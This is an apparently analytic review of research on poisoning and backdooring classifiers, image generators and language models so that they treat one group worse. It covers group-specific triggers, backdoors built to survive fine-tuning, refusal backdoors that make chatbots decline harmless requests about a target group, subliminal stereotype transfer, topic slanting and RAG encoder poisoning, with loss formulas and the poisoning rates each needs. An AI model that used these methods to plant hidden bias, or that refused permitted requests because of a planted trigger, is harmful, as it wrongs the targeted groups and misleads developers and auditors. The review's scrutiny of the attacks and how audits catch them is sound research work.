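Two of the paper's claims look weaker on inspection. According to the abstract, the attack increases bias by up to 90%. That figure was calculated by taking the increase in a gap that grew from 0.1 to 1.0 points and dividing it by the later value. The claim of stable accuracy also rests on weak models. In UCI Adult, three in four people earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would be 75% accurate. The plain-average model was only 70.8% accurate before the attack, and an owner might look more closely at changes in a model that worked well.

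Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, identify a further weakness in FairFed. It gives more influence to participants whose unfairness is close to the average, so an attacker who matches the average can keep nearly full influence. Their own rule uses each participant's unfairness score F directly:

influence = (η − F) ÷ sum of (η − F) over all participants

The server's operator sets η slightly above 1 so nobody's influence drops to zero. If η is 1.01, two honest participants each score 0.22 and an attacker scores 0.85, the attacker's influence falls from a third to 9%. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, the rule cut a stealthy attacker's influence by 41% to 54% compared with a control that ignored how much data each participant had.

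However, participants calculate their own scores, so the rule works only if they report them honestly. If the attacker in this example reported a score of zero, its influence would rise to 39%, more than an equal share. Trivedi and colleagues state this assumption and leave false reports for later work. They also found that the rule does not protect against unfairness when the honest participants' models are already unfair, and they have not yet compared it with FairTrade.

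### What the attacker needs

An outsider could plausibly poison about 1% of the training data, which can be enough to harm a small subgroup. Poisoning 9%, as Van and colleagues did in their experiments, would be difficult in a large, well-kept dataset, and 50% is realistic only for someone who supplies or prepares much of the data. In federated learning, one malicious participant in ten was enough, but an attacker's share of the averaged update shrinks as more people join.

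Attackers can succeed without seeing the target model, but their attacks may be much weaker if they plan them with a different type of model. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a standard set of small photographs. When they chose subgroups using the same type of model as the target, an attack of size 2 cut accuracy in the five worst-hit subgroups by an average of 63 percentage points, compared with 16 when they used a different type. *Adversarial Bias* leaves the effect of a mismatch between substitute and target to future work, so its results may overstate what an attacker could achieve by guessing the target model.

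### Why measuring the right group usually exposes it

Without a trigger, the share s in the formula for the visible gap is 1, so the target group's measured accuracy reflects the full harm. An auditor would need only about 65 test cases with known answers to have an 80% chance, the standard used earlier, of detecting that accuracy for Black women high-school graduates had fallen from 91.4% to 76.7%. *Adversarial Bias* says that its attack stays hidden only if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group.

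The auditor has to check that group specifically. If high-school graduates were 30% of the Black women in the data, accuracy for Black women as a whole would fall by only 4.4 points. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking models against a diverse, carefully annotated set of test cases, but point out that someone must first know which subgroups might be at risk.

The auditor also needs a baseline for the group's accuracy. The UCI Adult model classified 83.7% of people correctly before the attack, so these women went from about 8 points above the average to 7 below it. The accuracy gap measures only the size of the difference, not its direction, so it would hardly have changed. Comparing the group's accuracy with its earlier figure, or with that of a model trained on trusted data, would reveal the fall.

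In the federated experiments on UCI Adult, the plain-average model had a parity gap of 37 points before any attack. An auditor who measured a gap of 44 points after an attack would call the model unfair, but could easily blame the original data for the whole gap.

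## Can the unfairness lie dormant until a trigger appears?

Researchers have built comment filters, image classifiers and medical models that treat two groups almost equally on ordinary inputs but very differently when a trigger is present. Testing the target group's ordinary cases exposes most poisoning that works without a trigger, but it reveals little about these models. However, the attacker had a lot of help in these experiments, and most of them did not show how the trigger would get into real inputs.

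### Making a trigger depend on the group

The poisoned examples for an ordinary backdoor teach the model to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. Limiting those examples to one group does little to confine the trigger's effect to that group. Xue and colleagues tested this on a filter for toxic comments, adding the trigger only to comments about Jewish people and labelling them harmless. The filter then passed 97.6% of triggered comments about Jewish people, but also 97.4% of triggered comments about the comparison group. Treating every triggered comment as harmless already fitted the training data, so training never pushed the model to take the group into account.

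To harm one group, the adversary needs the model to do three things. It must answer ordinary inputs correctly, give the adversary's chosen answer when the trigger appears with the target group, and still answer correctly when the trigger appears with the comparison group. Luo and Shu combine these aims into one quantity for the training program to minimise:

total loss = L(ordinary inputs, correct answers) + L(triggered comparison-group inputs, correct answers) + L(triggered target-group inputs, adversary's answer)

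Each L is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the listed answer. L is close to zero when the model is almost certain to give that answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely.

The term for ordinary inputs keeps the model useful and lets it pass routine tests. It rewards correct answers but does not equalise the groups, so any accidental gap in the data can remain. The target-group term makes the trigger cause harm, and the comparison-group term limits that harm to the target group.

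These last two terms conflict because they require different answers to inputs that contain the same trigger. When Xue and colleagues added examples for the comparison-group term, the trigger's success rate fell from 97.4% to 24.4% for the comparison group, but also from 97.6% to 79.5% for the target group. Choosing a more effective trigger raised the target group's rate to 91.1%, while the comparison group's fell slightly to 21.8%.

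### Comment filters and image classifiers

*Un-Fair Trojan* (2022) describes a backdoor attack on federated learning that increased the demographic parity measure by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) instead uses ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker never touches the model.

One backdoored image classifier sorted photographs of faces into five age bands. With the trigger, it placed 97% of women but only 22% of men in the youngest band, nine years or under. The accuracy gap between women and men was 49.6 points with the trigger and 1.0 without it. A backdoor that did not distinguish between groups produced a gap of only 0.95 points when triggered. In photographs of skin conditions, the trigger made another classifier label 94% of dark-skinned patients' images malignant, compared with 12% for light-skinned patients.

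*BadFair* (2024) applied the same design to text. Its main test used RoBERTa, a small language model, and Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The attacker wanted toxic comments about Jewish people to get through the filter. The table compares the result with two other attacks, all at a poisoning rate of 15%. Label flipping is the subpopulation attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which uses no trigger.

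| Model | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Clean gap (points) | Triggered gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 89.3% | 2.67 | n/a |
| Label flipping | 71.2% | 75.8 | n/a |
| Group-blind backdoor | 88.7% | 3.87 | 0.42 |
| BadFair | 88.4% | 3.15 | 45.5 |

Label flipping did the most damage, but anyone who measured the filter's accuracy would have noticed it. The group-blind backdoor was well hidden and harmed both groups equally. The filter poisoned by BadFair was almost as accurate as the unpoisoned one, and its gap between groups on inputs without the trigger was slightly smaller than the group-blind backdoor's, so neither figure would have revealed the attack.

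On ordinary comments, the demographic parity gap rose from 14.3 points in the unpoisoned filter to 18.5 in the poisoned one. Xue and colleagues regard these figures as similar, but an auditor with a trusted filter for comparison might have asked what caused the 4.2-point increase.

Across three datasets and three models, the triggered gap ranged from 42.8 to 79.3 points. All the gaps above 56 points came from a test in which news stories about Asia were the target group and the filter misfiled them as sport. This shows the method can pick out a topic, but it is hard to see who would be harmed by the misfiling. The models included Llama-3-8B, although the researchers trained only its final classification layer.

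An attack can also use a trigger without lying dormant. In *FABLE*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) imagine a social media company that plants a spy at a rival to sabotage the rival's abusive-language detector. The spy adds a trigger to harmless posts linked to a minority group and labels them abusive. In a test on comments grouped by race, the attack cut one detector's accuracy from 75.9% to 66.0% and widened its parity gap from 1.7 to 2.5 points. The gap widened more in a detector designed to be less biased, from 1.1 to 10.3 points, and that detector's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 64.9%.

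A company would probably notice losses like these, which may suit a saboteur who wants the rival to look bad. The detectors were weak to begin with, since a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about the 72.6% of comments that were harmless.

It is also unclear how much of the harm depended on the trigger. Liang and colleagues describe the trigger as noise that reinforces skewed predictions, which suggests that the attack also harmed predictions on ordinary posts. But two group-blind backdoors in the same comparison cut accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 points. Such backdoors normally do little damage on ordinary inputs, so the test posts may have contained triggers.

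### Does the behaviour survive further training?

New training tends to overwrite what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint might therefore fade as the developer fine-tunes the model, even if nobody looks for the backdoor.

Luo and Shu tested this on multimodal models, which take an image and a question about it. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned checkpoint, and a victim such as a hospital updates it twice with new data. The attacker controls the original training completely but knows only the victim's general field. In the main test, on the HAM10000 collection of skin images, the attack targeted women, and the trigger was meant to make the model answer "melanoma". The trigger combined a pattern spread over the image with text added to the question.

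The attack uses two methods to survive later updates to the model. First, it separates triggered images of the target group from other images in the model's intermediate representations, instead of only changing the final answer. Second, the attacker simulates later updates before releasing the model and adapts the trigger to features that survive them. Both methods helped. After two updates, the triggered gap was 30.9 points with both, 24.2 without the changes to the representations, and 18.4 without the simulated updates.

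The table compares the new attack with versions of TrojFair and BadFair that Luo and Shu adapted for the same models. Triggered gaps are in percentage points, and the ranges cover three methods of updating a model. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the target group was men.

| Dataset | Attack | At release | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | New attack | 49.2 | 28.0–32.6 | 27.6–33.0 |
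| HAM10000 | TrojFair | 64.3 | 14.1–21.0 | 8.8–10.1 |
| HAM10000 | BadFair | 55.7 | 7.8–12.8 | 5.9–7.3 |
| CheXpert | New attack | 22.7 | 16.5–17.2 | 13.7–15.3 |
| CheXpert | TrojFair | 34.1 | 4.2–10.8 | 1.0–7.7 |
| CheXpert | BadFair | 32.1 | 4.7–6.7 | 1.6–3.6 |

The older attacks started with larger gaps, but fine-tuning removed most of them. The new attack kept more than half of its gap in every case, so developers can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor designed to survive it.

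Some of the harm faded, however. With the simplest updating method on HAM10000, the model correctly classified 11% of triggered images of women at release and 62% after two updates. By then it correctly classified 96% of images of women without the trigger, so the trigger still lowered accuracy for women by 34 percentage points, about half the drop at release.

The published percentages are consistent with a final test on images of 77 women and 133 men. At that size, the 30.9-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. The test therefore shows that a large gap survived, but it was too small to show which updating method reduced the gap most.

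In DeepSeek-VL, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the triggered gap on HAM10000 grew from 12 points at release to about 70 after two updates. Estimates worked out from the published totals suggest that the trigger initially damaged both groups, and that later training repaired the damage to men, the comparison group, but left women, the target group, worse off than before. With the trigger present, the model was right for roughly 24% of women and 36% of men at release, and for 4% of women and 74% of men after two updates of the simplest kind.

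The attack depended on the attacker having data similar to the victim's. When Luo and Shu prepared a trigger on HAM10000 and tested it on skin images from a different patient population, the gap never exceeded 12.4 points, and for one of the two models it stayed below 7.

These results measure persistence only if the victim's updates contained no poison. Luo and Shu write that they poisoned 10% of the training data "at each stage", which, taken literally, includes those updates and would mean the experiment tested repeated poisoning. Their threat model rules this out because the attacker has no access to the victim's data. The older attacks also would probably not have faded so quickly if each update had contained fresh poison. The updates were therefore probably clean, but the paper should have been clearer.

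Luo and Shu also tried replay, in which the victim mixes stored examples from earlier training into the new data so that the model forgets less. They report that this strengthened the backdoor, with a triggered gap of 71.3 points after two updates. They explain that replay preserves whatever the model learned earlier, including the backdoor.

This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Luo and Shu compare the 71.3 points with 58 to 69 for the other updating methods, but report 28 to 33 in their main results for the same model and dataset. Replay also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, to 70.6% after the first update, compared with about 93% for the other methods. A hospital that had only downloaded the checkpoint would not normally have the attacker's training examples to replay.

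### What an audit at release would have found

The new attack was not perfectly hidden when the attacker published the model. The gap on clean HAM10000 images was 8.35 points at that stage, then between 0.4 and 1.8 points after one update and between 0.6 and 1.5 after two. A hospital that tested the checkpoint as published would therefore have seen a much larger gap than one that tested it after an update.

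But at release the model was right about 83.9% of women and 75.6% of men, so it looked better for the group the attacker meant to harm. An auditor checking for bias against women would have found nothing wrong, and one comparing the sexes without a particular suspicion would have concluded that the model was unfair to men.

Even that conclusion would have been shaky. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 168 women and 258 men, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 7.6 points, so the true gap could have been anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

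It is also unclear whether the attack caused the gap. Luo and Shu give no figure for an unpoisoned model, and the checkpoints poisoned with TrojFair and BadFair had gaps of 9.3 and 8.3 points in the same direction. The images or the underlying model may have made women's cases easier to classify.

The later fall is also hard to interpret. Each stage used images from different parts of the body, and the number of test images also changed. The gap may have closed because of the extra training, or because the later images were easier for everyone. Telling these apart would require testing all three versions of the model on the same images.

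DeepSeek-VL's clean gap was 13.8 points at release and still about 10 after two updates. Where the totals allow its direction to be checked, it again favoured women. An audit would have flagged this model at every stage, but for a bias in the opposite direction to the one the attacker had planted.

### Everyday phrases as triggers

*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025) tests triggers that users supply themselves when they write prompts for image generators. Each trigger was a pair of common words, such as an occupation and an everyday activity. When a prompt contained both words, the generator changed something the prompt had left open, such as the skin colour, sex or age of the person in the picture. The picture still matched the request, so the user had no obvious reason to complain.

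An earlier version of the study, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), gives detailed results. For each trigger, the researchers generated 20 images from each of 300 varied prompts. The table shows how often the planted feature appeared. The middle column averages the results for each trigger word on its own.

| Planted feature | Model | Neither word | One word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
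| Doctor with dark skin | Clean | 7.3% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| Doctor with dark skin | Poisoned | 7.7% | 32.6% | 80.8% |
| Professor who is a woman | Clean | 6.4% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Professor who is a woman | Poisoned | 7.0% | 48.8% | 68.5% |
| Chinese person who is old | Clean | 12.2% | 27.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese person who is old | Poisoned | 14.1% | 36.2% | 68.8% |

These backdoors were only partly dormant, because a single trigger word alone raised the rate well above normal. An auditor who asked for pictures of professors might therefore have noticed the change without guessing the full trigger. A user who saw only a few pictures would have had much less evidence of it.

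Whether this counts as treating a group worse depends on the feature. Showing more women as professors could correct a stereotype, and Naseh and colleagues point out that the technique could be used to improve representation. An adversary could also use it to spread demeaning images or propaganda. Their experiments show that an adversary can use the trigger to control how a person is depicted.

Making the poisoned images with commercial AI tools cost $10 to $15. Just 400 biased images among 200,000, or 0.2%, were enough to make the planted feature appear much more often than in a clean model. The attacker also supplied 800 unbiased images to train the generator to add the feature only when a prompt contained both words, so the poisoning rate as defined here was 0.6%. Further training on as many as 50,000 clean examples weakened the effect but did not remove it. *AutoDebias* (2025) used the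 same method to create 17 poisoned generators for testing possible repairs.

### Could someone do this outside a laboratory?

The main results for classifiers come from poisoning rates of 10% to 15%. In the Jigsaw experiment, 15% meant tampering with about 27,000 comments, which would be hard for an outsider to do. At 1%, or about 1,800 comments, the triggered gap was 22.6 points instead of 45.5. The age classifier in *TrojFair* had a gap of 28.8 points at 1%.

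Less poison also made the trigger less selective. With 1% poison, it succeeded on 82% of target-group comments and 42% of comparison-group comments, and the figures for the age classifier were similar. Affecting so many people in the comparison group would make the attack easier to notice. These limits don't apply to Luo and Shu's attacker, who trains the model and can use as much poison as necessary.

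An outsider also has to prepare the trigger without seeing the victim's model. Xue and colleagues tested this by optimising triggers on other types of model before using them against RoBERTa. The gap was 35 to 38 points, compared with 45.5 when both models were the same type. Zheng and colleagues found similar results with images.

The attacker must know which training examples belong to the target group. These studies mostly used datasets that already recorded sex, age, skin type or religion. Xue and colleagues used a list of keywords to identify the news stories about Asia, and an attacker could do the same for any group that people mention by name. Identifying the target group would be harder with loan records that don't state the applicant's ethnicity.

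The finished model also has to recognise the group from the input alone. A comment about Jewish people usually makes its subject clear, and a photograph of a face gives strong clues about sex, but a close-up of a mole gives fewer. This may be one reason the trigger in the HAM10000 test also harmed men, for whom accuracy at release fell from 75.6% to 60.5% when it was present.

All the models were small by current standards. The largest had 8 billion weights, and the researchers barely retrained it. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to subgroup poisoning that used no trigger, so size probably offers little protection, but these studies don't settle whether that holds for group-specific backdoors.

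Getting the trigger into real inputs is a bigger practical problem. In the medical examples, someone would have to alter a patient's image after it was taken but before it reached the model. Luo and Shu's attacker would also have to change the question. To do this, an attacker would need an accomplice in the hospital or control of its software.

Anyone with that much access could often use an ordinary backdoor instead. They could add the trigger only to women's images, so the model would not need to distinguish women from men. Similarly, someone who wants to post abuse about Jewish people can add a group-blind trigger to only those comments.

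A group-specific backdoor is worth the extra effort when the trigger appears in everyone's inputs. For example, compromised software might stamp the same pattern on every image a clinic uploads, but only the target group would receive wrong diagnoses. This kind of backdoor can also be harder to find, because common detectors look for a trigger that works on everyone.

The comment filter is the most realistic of these cases because the person who benefits also writes the input. An abuser who knows the trigger can include it in a post without any access to the platform's systems. The platform would see a filter that performed well on its test data but kept letting certain abusive posts through.

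Using everyday phrases as triggers would solve the problem of access. Common words can work as triggers in image generators, but those triggers changed how people were depicted and did not need to distinguish between two groups of users. The closest evidence for a group-specific attack is a version of BadFair triggered by a type of sentence structure that a writer might use by chance. It succeeded on 79% of target-group comments and 32% of the others. The triggered gap was 20.8 points, less than half the gap with specially chosen words.

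## How can a language model be made to treat one group worse?

A language model writes whole answers, while a classifier can only choose from a few labels, so an adversary has more ways to make a language model disadvantage people. Researchers have trained models to refuse harmless requests that mention a target group, to repeat stereotypes about it, and to slant what they write about a topic. They have also attacked the search systems that supply models with documents. In several of these attacks, users trigger the attack themselves just by mentioning the group or topic.

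### Refusing to help

Al Mamun and colleagues used safety training to make a model refuse harmless requests about a target group. They added examples that paired these requests with the kind of polite refusal normally given to dangerous ones. They also added the same requests with another group's name and a helpful answer, so that the model would learn to react to the group and not to the subject of the request. This second set of examples serves the same purpose as the comparison-group term in Luo and Shu's training loss.

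The targets in the main tests were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers, and 12% of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. After this training, four models with 7 to 13 billion weights refused about 88% to 91% of harmless requests about these targets, but only about 2% of requests on unrelated topics. They still scored close to unpoisoned models on general helpfulness and safety.

Smaller amounts of poison also worked. At a poisoning rate of 2%, Llama-2-7B refused 68% of requests about the targets. When the researchers limited the refusals to one subject, the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, a rate of 0.2%, or 20 examples in a set of 10,000, made the model refuse 73% of requests. An adversary therefore needs much less poison to deny a group one particular kind of help than to make the model refuse them everything.

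Al Mamun and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who trains an adapter and uploads it for others to use. To test what happens when a developer builds on such an adapter, they fine-tuned a poisoned one on 10,000 medical questions and answers. The test used ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity at the start. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the finished chatbot refused 23% of questions from patients who said they were South Asian but answered almost all of the same questions from other patients, a demographic parity gap of 23 points. In nine other chat applications, on subjects such as education and careers, the gap reached 38 points at the same poisoning rate.

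The CV-screening attack described in the first section targeted Stanford graduates. A summary that contained a refusal listed no qualifications, so the candidate scored badly. With 1% poison, the system rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford CVs and 2% of the same CVs when they named another university. The paper gives the gap as 27 points, although these rates differ by 25.

When a chatbot refuses to answer a patient, the patient at least knows it refused, even if they can't see that it answers other people. The job applicant sees only a rejection, and the recruiter may never read the summary that caused it. Filters that check a model's output for harmful content don't help in either case, because neither the polite refusal nor the summary contains any.

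The gaps are easy to measure if someone looks for them. By the standard used earlier, an auditor would need only about 30 CVs from Stanford and 30 from elsewhere to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The medical chatbot's gap is much larger than the 5-point difference that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found between two groups in an ordinary model, but it would look smaller if the auditor compared broader categories, such as all Asian patients.

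Further training weakened the refusals without removing them. After 150 passes through 1,000 harmless examples about cricket, a poisoned Llama-2-7B still refused 19% to 27% of requests about each target.

The attack also worked in federated learning. When one participant in ten trained on poisoned data, the shared model refused 59% of requests about the targets, and the parity gap was 49 points. When that participant also changed its training objective to give refusals more weight, the gap rose to about 60 points. Refusals on unrelated topics stayed below 10%.

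### Why refusal is easy to teach

Safety training already teaches a model to refuse, so an attacker only has to make it start its answers with an apology more often, and the rest of the refusal follows as usual. To teach the model a new kind of answer, the attacker has to change what it writes from beginning to end.

Al Mamun and colleagues express this using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model now behaves in some way with probability p, and the attacker wants to raise that to α, the smallest possible change is:

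cost = α × ln(α ÷ p) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α) ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose an attacker wants a behaviour to occur 90% of the time. If the model already refuses a certain request 1% of the time, raising that rate to 90% means a KL divergence of 3.8 nats from the original model. For an answer that the model now gives once in a million times, the divergence is 12.1 nats. Changing the wording or content within that kind of answer adds to the divergence.

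Refusal is the smaller change to a model's behavior only if the model isn't already inclined to say what the attacker wants. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that refusal is the smaller change whenever rewording the answer adds anything above zero. For example, a model might refuse a harmless question only once in 10,000 times but give a stereotyped answer one time in ten. Raising refusals to 90% would then take a change of 8.0, while raising stereotyped answers to 90% would take a change of 1.8 plus whatever the rewording adds.

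Researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 prompts, either to refuse them or to give answers it would not normally produce. Training it to refuse required smaller changes to the weights, which may help explain why the detectors they tried missed nearly all of the attacks based on refusal.

### Passing on stereotypes through harmless-looking data

An adversary can teach a model a stereotype by training it on stereotyped text, but a developer who reads or filters the data may notice. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a stereotype using stories and computer code that never mentioned the target group.

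Their attack relies on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from training data generated by a teacher model, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait. In earlier experiments that Cho and colleagues describe, researchers gave a teacher an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate neutral data such as number sequences. Students trained on that kind of data could acquire the teacher's preference.

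One explanation starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The probability of a reply seems to follow this rule approximately:

log P(reply, given request and system prompt) ≈ ψ(system prompt) · φ(request, reply)

ψ and φ are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them item by item and adding up the results. The total is large when the two lists point in the same direction. A system prompt that contains a stereotype therefore makes some replies slightly more likely, even replies about zombies or sorting algorithms. Nobody could see this in a single story, but training on thousands of stories that all lean slightly the same way can push the student in that direction, until it behaves somewhat as if it had received the prompt itself. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established the mechanism.

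The researchers first weakened the teacher model's safety training so that it would accept offensive system prompts. They then told it that one of several stereotypes was true, for example that Muslims are dangerous or that poor people are lazy, and asked it to write ordinary stories and code.

Next they filtered the replies. A keyword search removed those that named the target group, and a second language model removed any that referred to it indirectly, including refusals and disclaimers. For code, another check removed replies that weren't valid programs. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 6,653 replies under the prompt about Muslims. The two text filters removed 847 of them, and the researchers used 3,700 of the rest. Mistral-7B mentioned the group more often, and the filters removed about half of its replies.

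Two models that detect unsafe content flagged some of the surviving stories, mostly for violence or sexual themes. The researchers checked the examples flagged for hatred or unethical content and found none that expressed the planted stereotype. But some of the text wasn't entirely benign. One reply advised a horror writer to build a story on stereotypes about ethnic groups, and a student model could learn to stereotype directly from such advice. This can't explain all the results, because code also passed on stereotypes to one of the models, and the detectors found almost nothing wrong with the code they checked.

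### How much the stereotypes grew

Cho and colleagues measured the effect with BBQ, a published set of questions about social stereotypes. They used questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might describe two people near the scene of a crime and ask which of them did it. The correct answer is "unknown". The score for a group is:

bias score = 100 × (S − A) ÷ (S + A) × (1 − accuracy)

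S is the number of stereotyped answers and A is the number that go against the stereotype. If a model answers 100 questions with 60 correct "unknowns", 30 stereotyped answers and 10 opposite ones, its score is 100 × 20/40 × 0.4, or 20. The score equals the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of opposite ones, so a rise of 20 points means the gap between them has grown by 20 answers per 100 questions in favor of the stereotype.

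The table shows how much each score rose above the original model's when the teacher and student came from the same model family.

| Planted stereotype | Stories: Llama | Stories: Mistral | Stories: OLMo | Code: Llama | Code: Mistral | Code: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Poor people are lazy | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
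| Black people are athletic rather than intelligent | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Men are better leaders | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Each figure is the highest the researchers recorded at any stage of training, which makes the attack look stronger and steadier than it was. Llama's average rise from code was 13.2 points after three passes through the data but 4.5 after six. Picking the highest of several noisy readings also tends to produce an apparent rise even if nothing has changed.

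The code data therefore had little or no clear effect on Mistral. The published scores for Muslims all fit a test of 82 questions, and on a test that size Mistral's rise of 2.4 points is only two answers. The largest increases are far too big to be explained by a few changed answers. One pass of training on the stories raised Llama's score for Muslims from 2.4 to 42.7, while training on neutral stories left it near zero.

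The effect was fairly specific to the target group. After three passes, Llama's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7 points, while the average for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0. The effect was less specific for the gender stereotype, where scores rose by 16.0 points for men and 8.4 for other genders.

The stereotypes also appeared in ordinary conversation. Another language model judged 18.8% of the original Llama's answers to be biased against poor people, compared with about 80% of the answers from the Llama trained on the stories.

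When the researchers planted the opposite ideas, such as that poor people are diligent, the corresponding changes were less than 5 points. They argue that even these changes show that the attack adds something new and doesn't just bring out what the model had already learned. But changes this small leave room for doubt, and the contrast suggests that the method mostly strengthens existing associations. An adversary may find it much harder to turn a model against a group with no familiar stereotype.

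The attack depended on several other conditions:

- The teacher needed both the stereotyped prompt and weakened safety training. With both, Llama's average rise after three passes through the stories was 21.6 points. With the prompt but normal safety training, its score fell by 3.4.
- The teacher and student usually had to come from the same model family. Stories written by Llama raised Mistral's average by 6.6 points, compared with 19.3 for stories written by Mistral, and they slightly lowered OLMo's.
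- The task had to leave room for choices of style. Solutions to maths problems never raised a score by more than 2.5 points.

Cho and colleagues consider these conditions easy to meet. Their claim seems right for an attacker who knows which model the victim uses, since developers often build on a few popular model families. It is less convincing for an attacker who publishes a dataset and hopes the right developer finds it.

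Another limit is that all of the student's fine-tuning data came from the biased teacher. A developer might mix this kind of data with other data, and these experiments don't show how much that would weaken the effect.

The claim that the attack barely affects a model's general abilities also looks doubtful. The paper reports changes of between −0.12 and +0.05 percentage points on three standard tests. But one of them, GSM8K, has 1,319 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by almost 0.08 points, and a single run could not produce the 0.03-point change the paper reports. The figures are probably fractions, which would mean that Llama lost 12 percentage points on a science test and 9 on GSM8K, drops that a developer could well notice.

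The attack is much harder to spot in the data than in the finished model. Anyone who ran BBQ before and after training would immediately see the larger changes.

### Slanting answers about a topic

A model can also answer every question and avoid obvious stereotypes while consistently describing its target in a bad light. Das and colleagues studied this in more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly using Llama-2-7B. Their results show how to slant a model's answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. They didn't target a group of people, but the same methods could be used against one.

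They compared fixed-word (syntactic) triggers with topic (semantic) triggers, and had another language model rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. The table shows average scores across the three topics and four poisoning rates, from 5% to 100%. Ranges cover two kinds of training example, in which the slanted text either replaced a normal answer or followed one.

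| Method | Trigger | Model that wrote the slanted examples | Score when the aim was negative | Score when the aim was positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several fixed words together | Llama-2 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.11–0.12 |
| EmbedX | Fixed words | Llama-2 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.37–0.48 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.21 | 0.13–0.14 |
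| Preference training | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.26–0.29 | 0.15 |

Virtual prompt injection was the most effective method overall. The attacker asks a capable model questions about a chosen topic and instructs it to answer negatively. The attacker then trains the victim's model on the questions and slanted answers, without the instruction. The victim's model learns to answer as though the instruction were always there.

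Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better than fixed words at making a model respond negatively. Most of that advantage comes from virtual prompt injection, the only method that used examples from the more capable GPT-4. Ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger did no better on average than the fixed-word methods. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of better examples.

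The averages also don't show that the methods needed different amounts of poisoned data. Virtual prompt injection raised negativity to between 0.25 and 0.53 with only 5% of the data poisoned, a poisoning rate that an outsider might achieve with a small dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect at 5%. It worked well only when all of the data was poisoned, raising negativity about OpenAI to nearly 0.6.

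Most of the poisoned models kept their general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 46%. Models poisoned by virtual prompt injection matched it, and most others were within 5 points. The most negative result in the comparison, a score of 0.61 for answers about Biden after preference training, came from a model that scored 21% on MMLU. Random guessing among the four options per question would score about 25%, so the attack had badly damaged that model.

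None of the methods made the answers much more positive. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original model's. One reason is that the model was already polite about all three topics. Das and colleagues also found that the model assigned lower probabilities to their positive training examples than to the negative ones, which would make the positive examples harder to learn.

Part of the problem may be that the scale measures only negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one can both score zero. These results show that the attacks did little to remove the remaining negativity, but not whether the model became more enthusiastic. That matters because an adversary could also disadvantage a group by making the model praise everyone else.

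### Poisoning what the model reads

Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the prompt before the model answers. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a company keep its chatbot up to date without retraining it.

The search usually depends on two small models called encoders. One turns the question into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each document. The system then picks the documents whose numbers best match the question's. An adversary can tamper with the documents, the encoders or both.

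Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *Your RAG is Unfair*, combine the two in an attack called BiasRAG. The adversary first publishes a backdoored question encoder that looks useful. Once download figures or comments suggest that developers have adopted it, the adversary places biased documents where those developers' systems are likely to collect them, such as on Wikipedia or Reddit.

Training the encoder involves the same three aims as a group-specific backdoor in a classifier. Here the harmful outcome is that a triggered question about the target group matches text expressing the stereotype, which leads to this loss:

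target loss = −log [ e^(q·b) ÷ (e^(q·b) + sum of e^(q·d)) ]

Here q is the encoder's list of numbers for the triggered question, b is the list for the stereotyped text, and the sum covers the lists d for ordinary documents. The loss falls as q moves closer to b and further from the d lists.

The biased documents have to be fluent, and they have to be relevant to many questions about the group because the adversary doesn't know what users will ask. They also have to contain the harmful material, so a reader might object to them. But they may be a tiny part of a large collection, and few people would read them unless something had already gone wrong.

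Bagwe and colleagues report high success rates with little effect on the system's usefulness, and say that standard fairness evaluations do not detect the attack. But it depends on more steps than most of the others, because a developer has to choose the tampered encoder, the system has to collect the biased documents, and the trigger has to reach the search. The researchers assume that the user's own words reach the search at some point. If the system strips out meaningless fragments, the adversary can use an ordinary phrase as the trigger, but the attack may then activate more often than intended.

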